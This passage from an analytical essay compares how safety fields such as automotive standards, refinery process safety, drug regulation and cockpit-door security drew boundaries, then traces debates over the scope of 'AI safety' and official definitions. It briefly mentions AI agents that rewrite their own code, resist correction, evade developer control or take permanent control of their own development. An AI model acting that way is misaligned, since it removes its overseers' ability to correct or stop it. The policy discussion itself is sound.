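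Here engineers analyse driving situations as well as components. They look for conditions, such as low sun or a partly hidden pedestrian, that could trigger a dangerous response, and change the design or restrict where drivers can use the system. They also have to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, which takes a lot of testing. A company would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a dangerous camera misreading to be 95% confident that such misreadings happen less than once in 100 million kilometres. Carmakers therefore also use simulations and seek out difficult scenes.

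### Attackers and AI components

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Failure rates are little help in estimating the risk from an attacker. If two independent safeguards each fail on one trip in 10,000, both will fail by chance on only one trip in 100 million, but someone who knows how to disable them can disable both on the same trip.

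ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines risk by how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do. Engineers list what needs protecting, such as the messages that control the brakes, and work out how someone could interfere with it. They then trace the steps an attacker would have to take and rate how difficult they are. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, a software vendor's guide, notes that the ratings for physical harm come from ISO 26262. But engineers also rate financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy. Carmakers could thus start managing several new kinds of harm without calling that work safety.

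Artificial intelligence was harder to cover in a separate standard, because a neural network can be part of a system that malfunctions or of one that works as designed but misreads a scene. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to the existing standards and extends them to AI components. One addition is a safety analysis of the data that engineers use to train and test a component, which could reveal, for instance, that too few images show pedestrians at night. The committee thought that uses of AI were too varied, and the technology was changing too fast, for detailed requirements, so each project instead has to make an assurance argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that its AI component is safe enough.

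| Standard | Source of harm | Main analysis | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning electronics | Severity, exposure and how well drivers can avoid harm | Requires communication with related disciplines |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate functions and foreseeable misuse | Conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour | Leaves faults to ISO 26262 and excludes cyberattacks |
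| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Feasibility of an attack and its impact | Refers to the early design phase of ISO 26262 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components | Training data, test results and an assurance argument | Extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

The boundaries are not always clear. If a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign and a camera misreads it, the camera performed inadequately, but the vandal also caused the error on purpose. Engineers in each field could reasonably think the problem belongs to the other.

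### Process safety before and after Texas City

American refineries had a separate process-safety rule long before the Texas City explosion. OSHA's 1992 standard applies to sites that hold listed dangerous chemicals or flammable materials above set quantities. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. They must also maintain critical equipment, review the risks of a change before making it, and audit their own compliance every three years. But the rule did not require them to publish how often their plants leaked.

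CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) reports that the agency found no effective system of process-safety indicators at BP or in the wider oil and chemical industries. In March 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the steelworkers' union to lead work on a standard set of indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported engineering body, had started drafting definitions in 2006. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, these became the basis for API's Recommended Practice 754, published in April 2010.

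The practice divides process-safety indicators into four tiers:

- Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks, including those that cause a death, a serious injury, a costly fire or an evacuation, or that release a large amount of a dangerous substance.
- Tier 2 covers leaks with smaller consequences.
- Tier 3 covers warning events, such as a process going beyond its safe limits.
- Tier 4 covers the condition of the company's own precautions.

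In testimony for API, Keim gave examples of Tier 4 indicators, such as whether a company completes training, emergency drills and inspections of critical equipment on time. Each company has to use Tier 4 indicators but chooses the ones that suit its plants. BP's count of overdue inspections at Texas City would have been a Tier 4 indicator.

API publishes the Tier 1 and Tier 2 results for American refineries. Between 2011 and 2025, reported Tier 1 events fell from 165 to 77 and Tier 2 events from 359 to 182, even though more refineries took part. Annual figures vary a lot, so API prefers a five-year rolling average of events per 200,000 hours worked. It reports that this average has fallen by about a third in both tiers since 2012.

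That figure overstates the improvement, because API's average for 2012 covers only two years, one of them 2011, the first and by far the worst year for Tier 1. The average fell less between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, by about 13% in Tier 1 and 21% in Tier 2. API acknowledges that progress has levelled off. The Tier 1 average reached its lowest point in 2020 and has since risen slightly.

Companies also report their own figures, and the set of companies reporting has changed. The CSB noted that the drafting committee had included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, though in 2022 it judged the result an acceptable alternative to what it had asked for. Even so, the figures are much more informative than the injury rates that reassured BP's managers. Anyone can see from them that serious leaks have stopped becoming rarer, and a refinery cannot improve them by preventing more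 slips. The hazard is still important in the wider industry. JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* attributes 41% of the 32 deaths recorded in oil and gas production in 2024 to explosions, fires and burns.

### Whether "process safety" was stretched too

A separate name can become popular and start to widen too. API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), the third edition, includes annexes for adapting the indicators to pipelines, drilling and retail service stations. OSHA's 1992 rule exempts retail sites, so the industry's term now covers places that the legal term does not. A fuel leak at a filling station is the same kind of harm as one at a refinery, though usually on a smaller scale, and companies can still count it in much the same way. This widening seems harmless as long as companies report the small sites separately from the refineries.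 CCPS (2025) reports that it had 275 members in 2024 and ran the first International Process Safety Week that year, which shows that the term is popular but not that it has become vague.

Heath makes a more serious complaint in *The Downside of Rising Interest in Process Safety*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman. He argues that people in the industry now take "operational risk" to mean process safety, and that companies have separated this risk from operational performance and handed it to safety professionals. In his view, the operations staff who run the plant have therefore become less responsible for its risks and understand them less well. He still credits the Baker Panel's report with "a huge amount of good" and notes that leaks from British offshore platforms had reached a record low in 2013.

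Heath's claim is a consultant's judgement, and API's refinery figures neither confirm nor refute it. It is plausible because operators who know that another department handles explosions may stop asking about an odd pressure reading. Ale and colleagues describe a similar change in engineering more broadly, in which designers added guards and barriers to finished machines and keeping systems safe slowly became a separate job from making them work. If Heath is right, assigning the risk to specialists caused more of the trouble than the name people gave it.

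### Safe drugs and drugs that work

American drug law treats safety and effectiveness as separate things to prove. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress also required substantial evidence that a drug works.

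Lawmakers made effectiveness a separate requirement, though they could have widened "safe" to cover it, since a useless cancer drug can kill a patient who takes it instead of a working one. The separate requirement made companies show that their drugs worked. When the Food and Drug Administration reviewed drugs that it had cleared on safety alone, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The agency still considers safety and effectiveness together when it decides on approval, so it can accept serious side effects from a drug that treats a deadly cancer but not from one for mild headaches.

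### The cockpit door

Airline safety specialists try to prevent accidents, while security specialists try to stop attackers. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government asked a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants how to protect cockpits. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the team judged that the safety risks of a stronger door were small compared with the risk of an intruder getting in. New international rules then required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry, and that either pilot could lock from their seat.

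The designers planned for pilots who fall unconscious. On the Germanwings Airbus A320 that later crashed, a crew member outside the cockpit could type an emergency code, which set off a buzzer inside. If nobody responded within 15 seconds, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot could override it by moving a switch to "LOCK". This disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it indefinitely.

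This arrangement works if the person inside the cockpit is unconscious or can be trusted. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps and kept the door locked. Nobody could break through it in time, and the crash killed all 150 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *A320, en-route Alpes-de-Haute-Provence France, 2015*.

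Other cases that BEA lists give mixed evidence on the doors. In November 2013, a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM, alone in the cockpit, set his aircraft to descend into the ground while someone knocked and called outside, and 33 people died. But in 2012, a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit and tried to use his code to get back in. The locked door probably helped keep him out, and passengers held him down while his co-pilot landed. In 1999, before the stronger doors, an EgyptAir captain got back to his seat but couldn't overcome his co-pilot's commands, and 217 people died.

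BEA did not recommend changing the doors. FlightGlobal quotes its reason: "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." BEA had considered fingerprint readers, keys that pilots take with them, and moving the door behind the front toilet so that pilots would rarely need to leave the secure area. It thought these would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. Nobody can count the hijackings the doors have deterred, so comparing known deaths on each side can't show whether BEA was right.

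BEA's investigators instead looked at how doctors assess pilots. Aviation authorities commonly accept a 1% yearly chance of a pilot becoming incapacitated in flight, because a second pilot can take over. That protection fails if the second pilot is locked out or the first is deliberately crashing the aircraft. BEA therefore suggested a target at least 100 times stricter, 0.01%, for mental disorders that could lead a pilot to do this, though it conceded that doctors might find the target hard to reach.

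The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. 50SkyShades' *Germanwings crash have cockpit doors changed* quotes a critic who objected that airlines would then have to screen flight attendants as strictly as pilots. The rule also means opening the door more often. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, after EASA made it optional.

The team in 2001 considered safety, comparing the two kinds of risk before making its choice. It could have given more weight to hostile pilots, because a Royal Air Maroc captain had deliberately crashed his aircraft in 1994. The crash in Namibia, sixteen months before Germanwings, was another reason to reconsider the choice.

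### How safety and security reviews are joined

Measures against attackers can also conflict with safety in cars. A security specialist may want a brake controller to shut down if someone has tampered with its software, while a safety engineer may need it to keep braking. Rescuers want a car's doors to unlock after a crash, but a thief could exploit any signal that unlocks them.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain effective communication between functional safety and related disciplines. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* describes this requirement as aimed mainly at cybersecurity. An annex shows where the safety and cybersecurity teams could exchange information, but it is only guidance. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ward pointed out that an earlier cybersecurity guide had detailed examples of how the safety and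 cybersecurity processes interact and that the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 had nothing equivalent. Under the published version, companies are expected to manage these interactions, but its general discussion of risk analysis says only that coordination with other disciplines "can support" the work.

European aviation law has also come to link safety and security. A 2018 regulation requires the European Commission, EASA and member states to cooperate where the two depend on each other, and newer rules require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety.

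These arrangements bring the right people together, but they do not settle whose view prevails if the safety engineer wants the brakes to keep working and the security engineer wants them to shut down. A design-stage review can also become outdated, as the review of the cockpit door did. Cybersecurity rules for software do little to stop a trusted person from misusing a switch.

Piatek (2025) goes further and proposes a single score that combines a vehicle's safety hazards and security threats, weighted by the part of the car. The score could help a company decide what to fix first, but it has the same weakness as BP's injury rate, because better security in the entertainment system could hide less reliable steering.

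### When a separate name works

A separate name helps only if the hazard is also measured separately. Refineries had a separate rule from 1992 but no standard way to compare leaks until 2010. Engineers can use different methods for different measures, as when they assess hardware by failure rates and hacking risks by attack paths.

Someone also has to be responsible for the hazard, with enough authority and money to act. That person should coordinate the work rather than do all of it, because the operator at the control panel will often notice the problem first. Heath's complaint about operations staff is an example of what can happen otherwise.

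The separate owners must be required to check whether a measure against one hazard makes another worse, and to check again when an accident casts doubt on the earlier answer. They also need to know in advance who will decide if they disagree. Four separately managed hazards make six pairs to check, and ten make 45. The number of pairs grows the same way for AI developers who divide dangerous capabilities into separate risk categories. A field that gives every new concern its own name will eventually have more conflicts than its staff can review, so it makes sense to reserve separate standards for hazards that need different measures or skills.

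## How AI safety has widened and narrowed

Carmakers wrote separate standards for faulty electronics, systems that misread their surroundings, and hacking, whereas researchers and governments have put most of the dangers of AI under the single term "AI safety". They disagree about what the term first meant. Some remember it as a term for preventing human extinction that later came to include car crashes and biased software, while others think extinction was one of the later additions. Whether the concept has widened or narrowed depends on which early use we take as the baseline.

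### Three accounts of where it began

David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, belongs to a community that thinks AI might destroy humanity. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make this worry respectable, by broadening it to include familiar problems such as self-driving car crashes. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. One of its problems concerns a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its only reward is for cleaning. The harm is trivial, but a far more capable machine with the same flaw could cause a disaster, so people with very different fears could work on the same problem. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of recent alignment research, also treats the 2016 paper as an early step towards more practical work.

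The label soon became too broad for some people in that community. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch, used the narrower term "existential safety" and openly set aside many other safety and social issues. "Alignment" was another attempt at a narrower name. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented it for the technical problem of building an AI system you can trust not to act against you. But the broad meaning of "AI safety" survived. When Krueger joined the UK institute, his fellow research director Yarin Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

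This is one participant's memory, and the 2020 agenda is not independent support for it. The vocabulary is also older than 2015, since Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox were writing about safety engineering for artificial general intelligence in 2013. But Krueger gets some support from Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who disagree with him about what the term should mean. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue for a very broad definition but accept that the focus on future catastrophes is as old as the phrase.

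Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering instead. They note that much AI research borrows the field's methods, and that its definition of safety already underlies the standards for many of the machines that now contain AI. Engineers also broadly agree on what that definition means, which makes it easier to measure changes against. Fearnley and Habli find two horizontal additions, systemic injustice and existential risk. They also find a vertical one, because researchers now count harm to mood and emotional wellbeing, where engineers had counted only severe psychological injury. They think the technology drove much of this change. A nuclear plant's control system follows fixed rules inside a known boundary, whereas a chatbot can discuss anything with millions of people and adapt to each of them.

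Existential risk is only partly a new kind of harm. Engineers have always counted death as a harm, and extinction is death on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli classify existential risk as new partly because it also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. It makes more sense to split the category. An AI system that escapes control and kills people would be a new and perhaps improbable cause of a harm that engineers already covered, so including it is causal and vertical widening. A system that leaves people alive but powerless would cause a new kind of harm.

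Some of their evidence on emotional wellbeing is weaker than it looks. They cite a finding that mental health got worse in over 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots, but that figure comes from simulated users, not people. They also quote the EU AI Act as banning certain manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The final Act, adopted in 2024, refers to "significant harm", which, according to its preamble, can include harm to psychological health.

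A deeper problem with calling this creep is that Fearnley and Habli compare what engineers meant by safety with what a larger and different group of people now mean by AI safety. This comparison would show widening even if no engineer had changed their mind. They partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say they are also considering the shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular.

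Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a third history in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024). She says that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams built the field and always defined it broadly. In her view, the UK then tried to narrow it to technical problems with future advanced AI, while the United States kept the older meaning. She cites a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The speech covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) recounts that Harris also asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

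The British record supports Nelson only in part. When the government introduced the summit in September 2023, it said the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control and leave bias and misinformation mainly to other international forums. But its discussion paper for the summit listed societal harms, including bias and disruption to labour markets, alongside misuse and loss of control. The new institute also counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems.

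Nelson's claim is better supported for the research itself than for the use of the word "safety". Researchers had studied biased algorithms for years, but they named the main conference they started in 2018 after fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Albergotti, researchers on bias and surveillance had until recently seen their fields as entirely separate from that of the small group concerned with catastrophe. If so, much of the apparent widening around 2023 was a merger of existing fields under one name when ChatGPT made all of them urgent.

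### What researchers had been studying

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the research literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* to test the idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched two large databases for papers about AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI or that applied only to a very particular use.

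They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when an image classifier fails on a blurred picture. Other large groups dealt with systems that people cannot monitor or understand and systems that meet the wrong requirements. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), reports that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways of reducing risk.

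The choice of search terms favoured this result. Statisticians and engineers use "robust" for any method that copes with bad data, and many of them would not have called their work AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. The review's categories also describe technical failures rather than the harm a researcher fears. A paper on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals goes under "lack of control enforcement" whether its author is worried about offensive chatbot replies or human extinction.

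Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community itself and concluded nearly the opposite, that its members generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Both studies could be right, since the first covered journals and conferences and the second covered a social network with its own funders and forums. Neither shows whether the term's meaning changed. Finding out would take a study of how authors used "AI safety" year by year, like the one that tracked harm-related terms through psychology abstracts.

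### All harms from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broadest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They choose between definitions by how useful they would be. A good definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophic and everyday harms often have the same source. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Most experiments also use existing models, whatever risk the experimenters have in mind. If AI safety covered only future catastrophes, two teams could run the same experiment and only the one that added a paragraph about future systems would be doing AI safety. They think this definition would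 mainly reward people who already saw AI safety in terms of catastrophe.

Their definition leaves out work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people flourish. It would still have large practical effects, because they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams and researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places.

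To show that the definition would reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks all projects by how much harm from AI each is expected to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. This is almost true by construction, since a community that ranks every project correctly cannot do worse than one that ignores some of them. It is less clear that real funders who adopted the broad definition would rank projects correctly. If Kitsik is right that labels affect where money and attention go, putting everything under one label will change what gets funded.

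Some people fear that work on catastrophes would lose out to other work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it promised to prevent more harm. They suspect that it often would not prevent more harm than other work.

The difficulty is estimating how much harm a project will prevent. Suppose one project against an everyday harm would save ten lives a year, and another would cut by 1% the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the second project would save an average of 100 lives a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it would save an average of one. Researchers' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by at least a factor of 100, so a definition that ranks projects on merit leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

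### Catastrophe first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for much longer than most, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending software fair are different problems, and that they need different names because people should think about them differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, made a milder version of the point, saying that people who mean deepfakes or the risks of open-source models should name them specifically.

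Yudkowsky also suspected that some bias researchers were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. He called this a guess, and the only evidence he gave was their scorn for extinction risk. Nelson's side could make the same accusation in reverse, since she thinks the British changed the meaning.

Texas City is a better argument for focusing on catastrophes than any suspicion about motives is. BP's managers watched the common harms they could count and neglected the risk of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe that has never happened is even easier to neglect. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues may have had a similar concern in 2021, when they defined machine learning safety research as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and "long-tail" (rare and extreme) risks.

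Kasirzadeh answers that safety engineering has always grown step by step. Early aircraft inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules over decades of failures, and AI standards could develop similarly. Lawmakers could require self-driving cars to obey speed limits and financial models to resist manipulation without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. Such visible results could also help sustain public support for work on more distant risks. She accepts that extinction is a legitimate research topic but objects to treating it as the only or the most urgent reason for AI policy.

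Her answer works for failures that people can survive and learn from. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators can examine the wreckage and airlines can change the rest of their fleets. If an AI system took permanent control of its own development, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. So the disagreement depends heavily on whether a loss of control would begin with smaller failures that resemble the large one. If it would, Kasirzadeh's programme of incident reports and near-miss databases would also guard against catastrophe, and the two sides want much the same thing.

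### Psychological harm but not systemic harm

Researchers at the University of York have looked for a boundary between these positions. Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on the less tangible moral, social and economic harms of AI. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) proposes adding psychological harm to the traditional list, partly because of what social media taught governments about protecting users. It excludes systemic harms, such as the ways AI can reinforce existing inequalities, because these create "intractable practical challenges for current safety methodologies".

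If a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to starve herself, an engineer can analyse the harm much like a physical hazard, because there is a user, a conversation that went wrong, a severity and a rough probability. The same methods are harder to apply to a hiring system that gives applicants from one group 2% fewer interviews across thousands of firms. No single rejection looks like an accident, and nobody can say which applicants would otherwise have got the job. The harm shows up only in a comparison of large groups, and engineers have no agreed way to decide how much of it is acceptable.

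Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object that a field should not exclude a harm because one profession lacks the tools to address it. A developer could satisfy every engineer and still leave a serious harm that nobody is responsible for addressing. This objection is strong if "AI safety" covers all work on harm from AI, but weaker if someone else, such as a discrimination regulator, is responsible for the hiring system and has the power to change it.

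Psychological harm may not be as manageable as the York proposal requires. Fearnley and Habli cite the psychologist Magda Osman's point that current laws and regulations do not define it, which makes it hard to decide which risks count. Engineers would also face a problem that inspectors have with stress at work, because much of the evidence comes from the people affected. Self-harm and psychiatric admissions would be easier to start with than low mood because they leave records.

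### The objection to an umbrella

The technology journalist Albergotti objects to combining these harms at all. He compares AI safety to an imaginary version of OSHA, the workplace regulator, that also has to check the safety of every product, cut carbon emissions and retrain laid-off workers ("retaining" in Fearnley and Habli's quotation is a misprint). He argues that no single agency or profession can deal with every effect of AI, and that people who try to keep criminals from making bioweapons should not also be responsible for the ethnic mix in generated pictures.

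He wrote this in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini model drew America's founders as Black. He feared that people would associate the whole field with this kind of dispute, making its less political work harder to defend. An attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI also worried that conservatives would come to take "AI safety" to mean "woke AI". Krueger now thinks this happened. He writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

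John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raised a related objection just after the 2023 summit. He complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". A word with so many meanings gives little guidance about what to do. The objection is fair for much of the discussion around the summit but harsh on the declaration, because one of its key sentences lists safety separately from human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

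The best reply to Albergotti is that a single field can be divided among several agencies. "Public health" covers vaccines, clean water and smoking, and nobody expects one inspector to handle all three. AI safety could likewise be the name of a large subject with separate teams, budgets and laws inside it. His warning about bandwidth is about agencies' remits, which governments can keep narrow even if the term is broad. This reply is weaker against his warning about politics, because a politician who dislikes one part of the subject can attack the name that all of it shares.

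Wang sees some use in the vagueness. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that groups can cooperate over without agreeing on exactly what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI brought together civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity in this way. But people can approve of the same word and still want different things. Wang contrasts the AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other, because the AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very expensive damage.

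Fearnley and Habli are more hopeful that disagreement will force people to be precise. Engineers in several industries write safety cases, which resemble the assurance argument for AI in cars. If "safe" could mean free from injury, distress or discrimination, the developer has to specify which meaning the argument covers, and for whom. But the developer may choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy. Both camps worry about this "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli cite the danger that companies will present general improvements in a model as safety advances, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that companies will talk about distant catastrophes to avoid regulation now.

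### New names for the government institutes

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute during the 2023 summit. Albergotti reported that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Within two years, both the UK and the US had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the government statement quoted by Computer Weekly. It would gain a criminal misuse team, set up with the Home Office. The change excluded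 bias from the institute's focus and gave more weight to crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which are far from the mass-casualty risks that had dominated the summit.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". The experts who objected included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had asked for a broad definition of AI safety in 2023. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued instead that "security" implies an attacker, so the new list covered harms with a clear perpetrator and seemed to omit AI systems that fail on their own. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it works.

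That fear has not come true so far. Although its name suggested a narrower remit, the institute continued to work on malfunction. It kept a programme on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Work on bias was less secure because the government had explicitly ruled it out.

The American change began earlier and went further. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that a new agreement for the US institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce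 Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Privacy and workforce skills were not among those examples. The risk of a new kind of catastrophe may not be demonstrable in advance, so this standard could exclude it. But CAISI's focus still included foreign influence, which is also outside the engineers' baseline because propaganda need not injure anyone. The administration had dropped some concerns about biased outputs and adopted others. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that autumn,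 for example, it measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote that the change continued the core mission under a new name. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the government to keep testing AI. He had a good case on weapons and cyberattacks, because CAISI stayed inside the same standards agency and kept working with AI companies.

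International bodies also changed their vocabulary. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in 2026.

### How official texts define the danger

Legislators have mostly decided which harms to prevent without defining "AI safety". The EU AI Act defines risk almost as engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. The Act's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It thus covers discrimination and threats to democracy without having to call them safety problems. A "serious incident" caused by a high-risk system can be a death, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

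American states have written narrower laws for the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, concerns "catastrophic risk". It covers three kinds of incident:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
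- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

| Text | Term | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk | Significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale |
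| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Critical harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

The state thresholds make it easier than the EU's to tell safe from unsafe, at least after an incident, because anyone can count deaths. Before an incident, someone still has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The thresholds also exclude many harms. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would never meet California's definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

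California addressed that harm in a separate law. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Illinois had banned the use of AI to provide therapy that August. These laws extend AI regulation to more harms without widening the definition of catastrophic risk.

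The EU has also narrowed its list of risks for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" from these models very broadly, but the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply names four risks they always have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to look for others.

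The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit, has kept "safety" in its title while its scope has narrowed in several areas and widened in one. Its editions of January 2025 and February 2026 both divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but the first covers 13 topics under these headings and the second covers eight. Bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global gap in AI research no longer have their own sections, because the second edition focuses on emerging risks from the most capable systems. It keeps the section on labour markets and adds one on human autonomy, which includes people's reliance on AI companions and the weakening of their critical thinking.

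In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The US government's new term names a technology instead of a harm, so the companies and their auditors will have a lot of influence over which harms the accord covers.

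## What the precedents predict for AI safety, and the evidence so far

If AI safety develops as older safety fields did, its breadth should cause the same problems. People who work on different harms will compete for attention, money and staff. Developers will improve the scores that are easiest to improve and mistake those scores for evidence about other hazards. Politicians will cut back the parts that have drawn opposition. Researchers have tested some of these predictions since 2024, though often with small samples or models that companies have since replaced.

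### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* published a similarly dismissive piece a week later. Critics of this kind often predict that fear of a speculative catastrophe will make people worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

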